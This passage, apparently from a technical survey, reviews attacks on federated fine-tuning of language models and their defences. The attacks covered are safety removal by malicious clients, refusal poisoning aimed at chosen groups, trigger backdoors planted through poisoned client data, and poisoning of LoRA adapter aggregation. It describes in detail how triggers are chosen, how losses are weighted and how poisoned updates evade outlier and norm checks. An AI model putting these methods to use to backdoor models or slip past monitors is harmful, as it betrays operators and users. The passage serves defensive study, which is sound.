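A shorter run on medical questions also tested whether the damage fades after the attackers leave. Nine honest clients trained alongside three malicious ones for about five rounds, and the attack success rate rose as high as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests. The malicious clients then stopped, and the honest ones continued for about six more rounds, but neither rate changed significantly. Only further safety training brought both below 10%, and it reduced accuracy somewhat.

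Many backdoors in small models fade as honest clients continue training, but medical exam questions contain little that would teach a model to refuse again. Removing a malicious client halfway through a run therefore does not undo the damage it has already done. The eight-round runs at the US weapons laboratories would also be long enough for this attack to work, if their models respond to it as these did.

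### How safety falls as malicious clients increase

Ye and colleagues' main experiments fix the share of malicious clients at 30%. *Safe-FedLLM* varies it from 20% to 50% on two newer models, in a similar set-up that also has ten clients, three per round and 100 rounds. The table gives the share of AdvBench responses that MD-Judge rated safe when the honest clients held LMSYS-Chat data and the server used plain FedAvg.

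| Malicious clients | Llama3.1-8B, BeaverTails | Llama3.1-8B, generated data | Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 75.77 | 75.77 | 96.15 | 96.73 |
| 2 of 10 | 20.77 | 15.96 | 66.92 | 49.81 |
| 3 of 10 | 14.81 | 12.31 | 44.23 | 31.35 |
| 4 of 10 | 7.31 | 10.77 | 39.81 | 19.04 |
| 5 of 10 | 7.69 | 6.54 | 24.42 | 13.65 |

On Llama3.1-8B with BeaverTails data, the first two malicious clients lowered the model's score by 55 points, and the next three lowered it by only 13 more. The first two had this effect even though the server drew neither of them in about 47% of rounds (56 of the 120 possible draws). The table has no figure for one malicious client, so it doesn't show how much of the 55-point drop a single client would cause.

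The counting formula gives a rough estimate of the score with one malicious client. If $s$ is 6.6%, the formula matches the measured score with two malicious clients. It then predicts 13%, 9% and 6% with three, four and five, close to the measured 15%, 7% and 8%. With one, it predicts 37%, about half the measured score without an attack. This estimate is an extrapolation from a crude model, which also wrongly predicts a perfect score when nobody attacks.

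Qwen2.5-7B starts with a higher score than Llama3.1-8B and stays above it at every share of malicious clients, although it has lost more points once there are five. The formula would match Qwen2.5-7B's score with two malicious clients and BeaverTails data only if refusals made up about half of the honest data. The honest clients' data came from the same source for both models, so much of the difference must come from the models themselves. An operator therefore can't infer one base model's tolerance from tests of another, even one of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B is still far from safe, since two malicious clients using generated data cut its score almost in half.

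Helpfulness again gave no warning. On Llama3.1-8B with BeaverTails data, it rose from 2.72 with no malicious clients to 3.34 with five.

### Teaching the model to refuse too much

A malicious client can also misuse safety training by teaching the model to refuse ordinary questions about a chosen topic or from a chosen group of users. Al Mamun and colleagues tested this attack, called refusal poisoning, with four targets: men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

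The attacker's dataset pairs harmless instructions about the target with polite refusals. For targets such as men, it also contains the same instructions about another group, with normal answers. This contrast teaches the model to refuse because of the group and keeps it helpful elsewhere. As with safety removal, honest clients' data does little to counteract the attack, because few of their examples are likely to concern the target.

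A client that controls its own training software can go further and change the loss function. Al Mamun and colleagues multiply the loss on each example about the target by a penalty $P > 1$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ell_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \begin{cases} P & \text{if example } i \text{ concerns the target} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the penalty for refusing when the client wants an answer, or answering when it wants a refusal. A larger $P$ gives refusing the target more weight in the client's training.

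The main federation had ten clients, which all trained LoRA adapters on Llama2-7B in each of 30 rounds. When 10% of clients were malicious, the model refused 58.75% of questions about the targets after data poisoning and 66.25% with the altered loss. It refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics. The bias, measured as the gap between groups in the share of questions the model answered, was about 49 percentage points for data poisoning and 60 for the altered loss.

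When two of ten clients were malicious, refusal rates for prompts about the Democratic Party reached 95% and 98%. The MD-Judge safety scores were 92.5 and 90, compared with 95 in a run with no malicious clients, and helpfulness fell by no more than 0.05. The refusal rate stayed above 90% when Multi-Krum or any of three newer defences was used.

A safety test that counts refusals of harmful requests will miss refusal poisoning. To detect it, a tester must ask the same harmless question about different groups and compare the refusal rates. This works only if the test includes the attacker's target, which could be anything from an ethnic group to the graduates of one university.

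Such a bias could do harm in a medical model. In an experiment without federation, Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 1% of an adapter's training data, then trained it further on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. Even after this medical training, the model refused 23% of medical questions from patients listed as South Asian, but very few of the same questions from other patients. In another test, training for 150 passes over 1,000 harmless examples about cricket reduced refusals, but the rates were still 19% to 27%, depending on the target.

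Al Mamun and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why refusals are easy to teach. They measure the change in a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when its response probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model refuses a question with probability $p$ and the attacker wants probability $\alpha$. The smallest change that achieves this keeps the relative probabilities of the different refusals, and of the different answers, as they were. Its size is

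$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

If the model refuses a harmless question 1% of the time, raising that to 90% takes a change of about 3.8. If the model gives a response from some set only once in 100,000 times, raising that to 90% takes a change of about 10.0. An attacker who wants particular wording within that set needs a larger change, because the relative probabilities of the responses in the set must also shift.

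This extra requirement makes new content harder to teach than refusal if the model starts out at least as likely to refuse as to produce the new content, which is plausible for a model with safety training. The paper claims that the requirement is enough by itself, but a model that almost never refused at first could still need a larger change to learn refusal than to learn the new content.

Their measurements support this. When they trained a model on identical prompts, learning to refuse changed the weights less than learning unfamiliar answers did. In a federated run, the poisoned refusal updates were closer to the previous shared model than were honest updates or updates that removed safety behaviour. A defence that looks for unusually large changes would therefore tend to accept the poisoned refusal updates.

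### What the experiments leave out

In most of these tests, at least 20% of the clients are malicious. Li and colleagues' run with one malicious client in fifteen (7%) is the most useful exception for a small group of organisations. Al Mamun and colleagues tested refusal poisoning with as few as 1% of clients malicious, but that share requires at least 100 clients and the federation they describe has ten.

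None of the tests used a share of attackers close to one phone in 10,000, which might be realistic for a keyboard app. The counting formula suggests that attackers at that share would have almost no effect if 3% of the honest data were refusals. If the honest data contained no refusals, nothing in it would counteract the attack, but the damage would build up very slowly.

The safety-removal results may also understate the threat from a client that controls its own software. The malicious clients in all three studies trained normally on bad data, and none scaled up its update. If one of ten clients multiplied its update by ten, it could replace most of the shared adapter in a single round, unless the server limited the length of updates. FedAvg weights clients by dataset size, so a client could also gain influence by overstating its number of examples. Simulations with equal datasets do not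 capture this risk.

All the federated experiments used models released in 2024 or earlier with fewer than 10 billion weights, and trained only a small part of each model. The results may not hold for a 70-billion-weight model, or for one whose clients train every weight, as at the weapons laboratories. Li and colleagues found more damage with LoRA than with methods that train fewer weights, so there is no obvious reason to expect full training to be safer.

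The researchers also simulated the clients, using public data in place of real records. The main tables give each result as a single number, with no measure of how much it would vary across repeated runs, so small differences between results mean little.

An operator can fill some of these gaps by rehearsing the attack on a private copy of the planned run. The rehearsal should use the same base model, number of clients and training settings as the real run, but replace one client's data with a public dataset of unsafe responses. After each round, the operator measures how often the model refuses unsafe requests, preferably using more than one judge. The operator then repeats the run without the attacker for comparison.

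The comparison run is necessary because data from honest clients can also leave a model unsafe. In Al Mamun and colleagues' federation of ten such clients, the MD-Judge safety score was 38.5 when no client included safety examples and 95 when each client included 15.

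## Checking for backdoors planted through client data

Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests can reveal that its safety training has been removed, but it will usually miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger. A backdoor also doesn't require a malicious client. In two experiments from 2026, models trained entirely by honest clients learned backdoors from poisoned text in the clients' own datasets.

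### What the attacker trains for

A backdoored model has to do two jobs. Write $x \oplus \tau$ for an input $x$ with the trigger $\tau$ added, and $y^*$ for the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for weights $w$ that minimise

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\bigl(f_w(x),\, y\bigr) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\bigl(f_w(x \oplus \tau),\, y^*\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. The first term is the clean loss, which keeps the model useful on ordinary inputs. The second term falls as the model learns to produce $y^*$ whenever the input contains the trigger.

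A client that controls its own software can set $\lambda$ directly, while an outsider who only supplies text sets it through the share of examples that carry the trigger. If that share is $p$, the average loss is $(1-p)$ times the clean term plus $p$ times the triggered term, which is equivalent to $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. With 10% poisoned data, $\lambda$ is 1/9. Such a small weight can be enough because few clean examples contain the trigger, so the model can reduce both losses at once with little conflict.

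Image backdoors usually pair a pixel pattern or a natural feature with a single label. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers to label pictures of one airline's planes as trucks.

Text gives the attacker more possible triggers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers used in earlier research, including fixed strings, sentence structures, writing styles, punctuation marks and mentions of future events. A scan for odd strings may find a rare word, but it won't find a common adverb or a writing style, because every word is ordinary. A topic can also be a trigger, as in refusal poisoning.

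In published experiments, backdoors have made models switch from English to German, print gibberish, output a fixed false headline or invite the reader to click on a link. Souly and colleagues also trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, so it would pass a standard safety test.

Besides the attack success rate, Souly and colleagues measure clean accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally without a trigger, and near-trigger accuracy, which is how often it behaves normally when the input contains something similar to the trigger. Low near-trigger accuracy helps a tester, because a rough guess at the trigger may then set off the backdoor. In one of their experiments, near-trigger accuracy dipped after poisoning and quickly recovered during further clean training. Further clean training may therefore make a backdoor harder to find even while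 weakening it.

### Two attacks from 2022

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors on rare phrases lasted longer than those on common ones. Two attacks from 2022 build on this effect.

Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, store the backdoor in the embeddings of a few rare two-letter strings. The malicious client first trains normally on its own data. It then freezes everything except those embeddings and trains them on inputs that contain the strings. Honest clients barely change these embeddings. If one malicious client sends the update $u_a$ in a round with $q$ clients, plain averaging changes a trigger embedding $e$ to

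$$e_{t+1} \approx e_t + \frac{u_a}{q}.$$

Averaging shrinks the attacker's change to the embeddings, but later rounds don't reverse it, so the attacker's contributions add up. Because the rest of the model keeps changing, the attacker's client trains the embeddings with gradients from several versions of the shared model, including ones it received in earlier rounds.

Yoo and Kwak tested DistilBERT, a small language model, as a text classifier in a federation of 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. When 1% of clients were malicious, the backdoor's final success rate on a news dataset was between 87% and 98%, depending on how much the clients' data differed. On a simpler sentiment dataset, 0.1% was enough for a success rate above 90%. At that share, a malicious client takes part in one round in 100 on average, so about two poisoned updates were enough over the 200-round run.

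The attack needed more malicious clients when the model generated text. Yoo and Kwak also trained BART, a text-generating model, to write news headlines, and tried to make it output one false headline whenever the trigger appeared. BART produced that exact headline 63% of the time when 3% of clients were malicious, and 85% of the time when 5% were.

Norm clipping did little against the rare-word attack because the attack changes so few weights. Taking the median of client updates worked well, since most clients barely change the embeddings of rare words, but it made aggregation four to five times slower. Training only LoRA adapters on attention matrices leaves the embeddings frozen, so this attack cannot change them.

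Zhang and colleagues extended the idea from rare words to any weights that honest clients seldom change. In their attack, Neurotoxin, the attacker compares the shared models from two successive rounds to find the $k$% of weights that changed most. It sets its own gradient to zero for those weights, so the backdoor forms in the others. A small $k$ works best because a few weights account for most of the norm of the honest clients' average update. If $k$ is too large, the attacker has too few weights left to train.

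The main Neurotoxin test used a next-word model and 8,000 simulated devices, with ten devices per round and norm clipping. After the attacker left, the ordinary backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 11 rounds, and the Neurotoxin version's for 67. When the trigger was a single common word, they stayed above 50% for 32 and 122 rounds, respectively.

Adding a little noise to the model weakened Neurotoxin more than the ordinary attack. In one comparison, it cut the number of rounds with backdoor accuracy above 50% from 70 to 41 for Neurotoxin and from 17 to 13 for the ordinary backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise affects every weight equally, including those honest clients leave alone. The largest language model they tested was GPT-2, with about 120 million weights, so these durations may not apply to adapters on a model with billions.

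### Why some backdoors last

Suppose training has brought the triggered loss to a minimum, and later honest rounds then move the weights by $\delta$. The loss rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the triggered loss. A backdoor therefore lasts if honest rounds hardly move the weights it depends on, or if the loss is flat enough for the movement not to matter. If the movement is random, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the expected rise is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the trace of $H$ (the sum of its diagonal entries). Zhang and colleagues measured this trace on an image task and found it smaller for Neurotoxin than for the ordinary attack, which fits its longer life.

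Training on honest clients' data works directly against a backdoor if that data pairs the trigger with normal responses. Otherwise, the backdoor fades only as a side effect of the model learning other things.

A backdoor's success rate when the attacker leaves does little to predict how long the backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues continued training a model with 6.9 billion weights, mixing in examples that taught it to switch language when a trigger appeared. Three different mixtures all brought the success rate close to 100%. During at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, the backdoors faded slowly but at different speeds, and one that faded faster than another at first later had the higher success rate. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues decline to say what caused the differences.

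Further training of a different kind may remove more. Souly and colleagues found that later fine-tuning removed the backdoors they had planted in pre-training, but they cite an earlier experiment in which backdoors in a larger model from Anthropic survived safety training.

This assumes that the attacker eventually leaves. If the poisoned text is in honest clients' datasets, those clients train on it again in every round they join, so the backdoor has no chance to fade before the run ends.

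### Poison in honest clients' data

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, February 2026) studies the case in which honest clients collect poisoned text that an outsider has published or contributed to a crowd-sourced dataset. In the experiments, ten clients trained rank-4 adapters on Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B for 100 rounds, using one of two sets of factual questions. The trigger was either a common adverb or an inserted string that normal text would not contain.

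When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 93% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. A common adverb worked about as well as a trigger as strange strings did. The success rate exceeded 70% with 2% of the data poisoned and levelled off near 95% once about 6% was poisoned. Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly.

The attack succeeded much less often when few clients had poisoned data. When 10% of one client's data was poisoned and the other clients' data was clean, the success rate stayed below 1%. With four such clients, it passed 60%. Their poisoned examples made up 4% of all the data, yet poisoning 2%, spread evenly over ten clients, worked at least as well by the reported figures. One likely reason is that a client with many poisoned examples soon learns the backdoor locally, so the rest of those examples add little, and averaging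 across clients dilutes what it has learned.

Spreading the poison also hides it. Suppose each affected client's update contains the same extra movement of length $b$ in a backdoor direction, and a share $\rho$ of clients is affected. If all clients count equally, the average moves by $\rho b$ in that direction. An affected client's own update differs from the average by

$$b - \rho b = (1-\rho)\,b.$$

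If a backdoor shifts each affected client's update by $b$ and one client in ten is affected, the shared model moves by $0.1b$ and the affected client's update differs from the average by $0.9b$. If all ten are affected, the shared model moves by the full $b$ and no client stands out. A rule that looks for unusual clients is therefore least effective when the backdoor is strongest. Using the median doesn't help either, because the median shifts too, and Krum can only choose among updates that all contain the backdoor.

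Two defences, Krum and FreqFed, which looks for malicious updates by frequency analysis, kept attack success near zero while fewer than half the clients were affected, but failed once most clients were. A third defence, FoundationFL, let attack success rise even when fewer than half were affected. The paper's abstract calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, which is too strong because Krum and FreqFed worked well when only a minority of clients were affected.

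Zhao, Hu and Liu propose a measure, the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio, but no defence. They estimate the backdoor direction by subtracting the average update of clean clients from that of affected clients. They then divide the squared length of the global update's component along this direction by the squared length of the remainder. The ratio rises early in training, while the model is learning the backdoor, and falls afterwards, because triggered examples then produce little loss and small gradients. An operator who screens updates only late in a run could therefore miss the rounds when the backdoor signal is strongest.

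The ratio is a research tool, since calculating it requires knowing which clients hold poisoned data. It is highest when about half of the clients hold such data. Beyond that point, it falls even as the attack gets stronger, because fewer clean clients remain for comparison, and if every client is affected, there is no clean average to subtract.

### Filtering examples instead of clients

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) tested more triggers and models, and proposed a filter. In the main experiment, 25 honest clients each held data that was 10% poisoned. On three of the four question-answering datasets, the clients split 5,000 training examples, so each had 200, of which 20 were poisoned. The target output was a sentence inviting the reader to click a malicious link. The table gives the attack success rate without a defence.

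| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 98.08 | 78.15 | 99.00 | 99.45 |
| Inserted sentence | 95.42 | 94.25 | 99.20 | 99.55 |
| Words in two parts of the input | 21.46 | 47.95 | 96.79 | 99.20 |
| Writing style | 92.33 | 99.90 | 99.80 | 99.30 |

The writing-style trigger worked about as well as the inserted-sentence trigger, even though it adds no fixed string that a scan could find. The two-part trigger was much weaker on WebQA and FreebaseQA, where the attacker had to place it in the instruction and the question because the examples had no background passage.

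Using a larger model did not protect against backdoors. On FreebaseQA, *ProtegoFed* reports attack success rates between 78% and 99% for nine models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and 97.9% for the largest.

Robust aggregation mostly failed, as the calculation above predicts when every client is affected. Attack success stayed above 90% in 12 of the 16 combinations of trigger and dataset with Krum, and in 12 with the median. But with the writing-style trigger on NQ, all five robust rules cut success to about 20% or less. An operator shouldn't rely on these exceptions, because the paper doesn't explain them and its tables give single figures without any spread.

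Rejecting whole clients would waste clean data even if it worked. If 10% of a client's examples are poisoned, rejecting that client also discards the 90% that are clean, and if every client is affected, rejecting them all leaves no clients to train with. The filter in *ProtegoFed* therefore looks for poisoned examples inside each client's dataset.

One check relies on the fact that poisoned questions all lead to the same output, while clean questions have many different answers. Before training starts, each client computes a separate gradient for every example, using one small adapter matrix in the model's last layer. It converts the gradients to frequencies, much as image compression does, and groups similar examples together. The client then treats its largest group as clean, which is wrong if most of its data is poisoned.

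To correct such mistakes, each client sends the server the centre of its largest group. The server groups these centres and sends back the centre of the largest resulting group as a shared reference point. Each client then repeats the grouping with this point included and trains only on the examples grouped with it. The procedure runs once and takes about 1% of the total training time.

The filter reduced attack success to zero in all 16 combinations and found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples. GraCeFul, an older filter built for centralised training, also reduced attack success to zero on FreebaseQA, but elsewhere attacks still succeeded up to 94% of the time. In *ProtegoFed*'s tests, GraCeFul often had too few examples to separate the groups when it was given only a single client's data.

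The new filter also discards clean data. With the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the reported detection scores imply that almost half of the examples the filter removed were clean, though accuracy didn't drop. On entirely clean datasets, the filter lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The filter's main weakness is its assumption that the largest group of centres represents clean data. It fails when poisoned examples dominate every client's data, although an attack on that scale would be easier to notice. *ProtegoFed* also tested an attacker who tried to evade the filter by linking one trigger to four different outputs. The filter found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so an operator can learn little from this test about attacks that both evade the filter and succeed.

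### Does a fixed number of poisoned examples suffice?

Both 2026 papers describe the amount of poison as a share of the data. Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, argue that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Into this data they inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to print gibberish after a trigger.

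The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but on none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this barely weakened the backdoor.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what federated clients do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For each poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved the same way.

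An operator can't apply this number directly to a federated run, because all of these experiments trained one model in one place, with each step building on the previous one. Federated clients train in parallel before the server averages their updates.

A rough calculation shows what averaging changes. Suppose each poisoned example pushes the model by $a$ towards the backdoor every time a client trains on it. In centralised training, one pass over $n$ poisoned examples gives a total push of $na$. Now divide the data among $N$ clients of equal size that train for $T$ rounds, with one pass per round and the same batch size and learning rate. If the server draws $q$ clients per round, each example takes part in a share $q/N$ of the rounds and counts for $1/q$ in the average. The expected total is

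$$T \cdot \frac{q}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{q} \cdot na = \frac{T}{N}\, na.$$

With 250 poisoned examples spread over ten hospitals, the push is $2{,}500a$ after 100 rounds, ten times the centralised figure, and $200a$ after eight rounds. With 10,000 phones and 100 rounds, the push is only $2.5a$. So an attacker should need more poisoned examples if the operator adds clients, but may need about the same number if existing clients collect more clean records, as in centralised training.

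The calculation leaves out that the push gets weaker as the model learns the backdoor, and that honest training may undo part of it. The formula also gives the same result for 100 poisoned examples at one client as for ten at each of ten clients, but the February results suggest that spreading them helps the attacker.

The order of the steps could also matter. Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. If so, ten clients that each take one poisoned step in parallel would have less effect than ten such steps in a row. Neither 2026 paper can settle this hypothesis, because both varied the share of poison in datasets of fixed size.

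An operator can estimate how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor in its own run. As with safety removal, it can rehearse the attack, here using a harmless backdoor such as a made-up word that makes the model answer in another language. It can repeat the rehearsal with different numbers of poisoned examples, first placing them all at one client and then spreading them across all clients. The estimate may not hold for other triggers, but the operator can compare it with how much text one outsider could get into the data. If 50 examples are enough and a single patient can send a hospital 50 messages, the hospital should limit how many messages from one patient it uses for training.

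## Choosing how adapters are combined: attacks on low-rank updates

A client that trains a LoRA adapter sends the server two matrices, $B$ and $A$. The usual method, FedIT, averages the $B$s and the $A$s separately and multiplies the two averages, so the result differs from the average of the clients' products. Because the server averages the matrices separately, it may also check them separately, which can miss an update that is harmful only when the matrices are multiplied.

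### Two averages that disagree

In the smallest possible adapter, each matrix is a single number. Suppose one client sends $(B, A) = (1, 1)$ and another sends $(-1, -1)$. Each product $BA$ is 1, so both updates would raise the weight by 1. But the server averages the $B$s and the $A$s separately, and both averages are 0, so the weight doesn't change.

The opposite can also happen. If the clients send $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both products are 0, so neither client's update would change the weight on its own. But both averages are ½, so the server raises the weight by ¼.

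For $q$ clients with equal weight, and bars for averages, the gap between the two methods is

$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_i B_iA_i - \bar B\bar A = \frac{1}{q}\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A).$$

The gap vanishes if all clients have the same $B$ or the same $A$, and it tends to grow as clients differ more in both. In *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) found that the gap widened when clients trained longer between rounds and narrowed in later rounds. They split the data among clients at random, so non-IID data would probably widen the gap.

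The gap lowers accuracy even without an attacker. When three clients trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the model scored 83.57% on a set of commonsense tests with separate averaging and 85.99% with exact averaging. Training on the pooled data gave 86.37%.

Separate averaging also changes what a malicious client contributes. Let a share $\alpha$ of clients send $B_m$ and $A_m$, while the honest clients' matrices average $B_h$ and $A_h$. The server applies

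$$(1-\alpha)^2 B_hA_h + \alpha(1-\alpha)(B_hA_m + B_mA_h) + \alpha^2 B_mA_m.$$

With two attackers among ten clients, the attackers' own product counts for 4% of the total instead of 20%. The two mixed products count for 16% each, and no client submitted them, so the server can't find them by inspecting each client's submission separately.

### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

A server that limits the lengths of $B$ and $A$ separately also caps their product, but only at the largest value those lengths allow, which honest adapters may never approach. For example, in a rank-2 adapter for a layer with one input and one output, $B$ is a row of two numbers and $A$ is a column of two. If $B$ is (1, 0), the product is 0 when $A$ is (0, 1) and 1 when $A$ is (1, 0). The server would treat these two adapters alike because every matrix in them has length 1.

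*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Gradient Assembly Poisoning, an attack on servers that check matrices this way. Two of the ten clients are malicious, and all ten take part in every round. The malicious clients work separately, see only the shared adapter and their own data, and can send any matrices they like.

Each attacker first trains a target adapter on its own machine, which gives wrong answers to chosen questions and normal answers to others. During the run it does no more training. It calculates which matrices to send so that the server's averages move towards the target. Writing $\Theta$ for either $A$ or $B$, and $\Theta^*$ for its target, client $i$ solves

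$$\min_{\Theta_i}\ \bigl\|\mathbb{E}[\bar\Theta \mid \Theta_i]-\Theta^*\bigr\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Theta_i-\Theta_i^{\text{prev}}\|\le\delta,\quad \|\Theta_i-\mu\|\le\gamma.$$

The first limit stops the matrix from changing faster than an honest client's would, and the second keeps it close to $\mu$, the clients' mean. The harm builds up over many small steps.

Dong and colleagues tested five models at rank 8 or 16 on a public set of 15,000 instructions. Each table cell shows the result without the attack, then with it. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher perplexity means less natural text.

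| Model | Answers with malicious content (%) | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.43 → 6.55 | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.39 → 3.66 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 3.13 → 5.13 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.32 → 5.60 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 |

The damage is modest. The increase in errors of more than 800% cited in the abstract is a rise from 0.81% to 7.56% of LLaMA-7B's answers on geography and engineering. LLaMA-13B's BLEU score falls from 0.83 to 0.71 in the text but rises in the results table. Dong and colleagues describe the damaged output as fluent, but perplexity at least doubled in three of the five models, so an operator tracking perplexity would have had a warning.

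The attack needed 42 rounds to reach its target success rate on LLaMA-13B and 33 on ChatGLM-6B, compared with 82 and 75 for ordinary data poisoning. A run of eight rounds would end long before either attack reached that rate.

Three detectors caught almost none of the malicious updates. A length check with a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations caught none. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers along the main direction of variation, also caught none and had a false-alarm rate of almost 14%. FoolsGold, which looks for clients that send suspiciously similar updates, caught 1.2%.

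The length check may have been unable to detect the two attackers. Suppose the server estimates the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the same ten matrices, and the attackers' matrices each lie at distance $D$ from the mean. The ten squared distances then add up to at least $2D^2$, so $\sigma^2 \ge 2D^2/10$ and $D \le 2.24\sigma$, which is below the threshold of $2.5\sigma$ however large $D$ is.

A larger problem is that Dong and colleagues' results don't show how much of the damage comes from averaging $A$ and $B$ separately, because they did not test a version of the attack against a server that averages the products. Such a version might work just as well. The attack steers $A$ and $B$ towards their targets separately and never uses their product in its calculation, and it resembles older attacks that keep malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones.

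They suggest two remedies and test neither. One is to apply stricter checks to the most sensitive layers, such as the attention layers. The other is to check each client's product, which they warn would give up some of LoRA's efficiency. The extra cost can be small, though, because the server can compare two products without computing either:

$$\langle B_iA_i,\, B_jA_j\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\bigl[(B_i^{\top}B_j)(A_jA_i^{\top})\bigr].$$

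Both brackets are only $k \times k$ matrices for an adapter of rank $k$. These values are enough to calculate the length of every product and the distance between any two, which is all Krum requires. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix at rank 16, one comparison takes about 2 million multiplications, while forming a single product takes 268 million.

The server needs to apply the same quantity it checks, so checking clients' products is not enough if it still averages the matrices separately. The clients that sent $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would both pass, since their products are zero, but averaging their matrices would still change the weight.

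### Four ways to combine adapters

The table compares how many numbers each client sends and receives per round under each of the server's options. The figures are for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, ten clients and rank-8 adapters.

| Method | Sends | Receives | Exact average? | Works with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average $A$ and $B$ separately | 65,536 | 65,536 | No | Yes |
| Average the products and return the whole matrix | 65,536 | 16,777,216 | Yes | No |
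| Freeze $A$ and average $B$ | 32,768 | 32,768 | Yes | Yes |
| FedEx-LoRA | 65,536 | Up to 720,896 | Yes | No |

The last column follows from what the server has to know. Secure aggregation would reveal only the sum of the $B$s and the sum of the $A$s, which do not determine the sum of the products. Clients could upload the products instead, but each upload would then be 256 times as large.

Averaging the products directly is simple, but the average doesn't fit in a rank-8 adapter. With ten clients, its rank can reach 80. If the clients kept training an adapter of that size, the rank could grow tenfold again in the next round. The server could instead add the average to the frozen weights and give every client a fresh adapter. When Singhal and colleagues tried this on a small language model, the model's mean score on six language tests fell to 53, compared with 84 for their own method.

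In FedEx-LoRA, the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately, calculates the gap between the product of those averages and the average of the clients' products $BA$, and adds the gap to the frozen weights. Clients receive the averaged adapter and the gap, which the server compresses into two thin matrices. Singhal and colleagues report that separate averaging needs 92% to 98% as much communication as FedEx-LoRA, but their count includes the initial download of the whole model, and they used only three clients. Sending the gap takes more communication as the number of clients grows, and at 256 clients it would take as much as sending the whole matrix. The server can send a smaller approximation, but then the average is no longer exact.

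Singhal and colleagues did not test FedEx-LoRA against attacks, but its design could make an attack harder to undo. In ordinary LoRA, an operator who discovers an attack can delete the adapter and get the base model back. FedEx-LoRA writes part of each round's update into the base weights, including part of what malicious clients sent, so the operator must keep a clean copy of the original weights.

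Freezing $A$ uses the fewest resources of these options. Every client keeps the same random $A$ and trains only $B$, so the average of the products $BA$ equals $\bar B A$, where $\bar B$ is the average of the clients' $B$ matrices. Freezing $A$ also makes a limit on the length of $B$ a more meaningful check, because it limits the actual change to the weights. The rows of a large random $A$ have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so the length of $BA$ is almost proportional to the length of $B$.

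Freezing $A$ makes the adapters less flexible. On the commonsense tests, it scored 77.35%, about six points below separate averaging. On a mathematics test with Gemma-2 9B, it scored slightly higher than separate averaging, 75.04% against 74.57%. Both experiments had only one round of averaging, so they provide little evidence about longer runs.

None of the four methods prevents model replacement. An attacker can scale up its product when the server averages exactly, or its changes to both matrices when the server averages them separately. Exact averaging is still useful because it lets robust aggregation work on the changes the model will receive. For ten hospitals that let the server see their updates, FedEx-LoRA with checks on the products seems sensible. If they use secure aggregation, freezing $A$ avoids the mismatch, but the server still can't check individual updates.

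### Does low rank itself protect?

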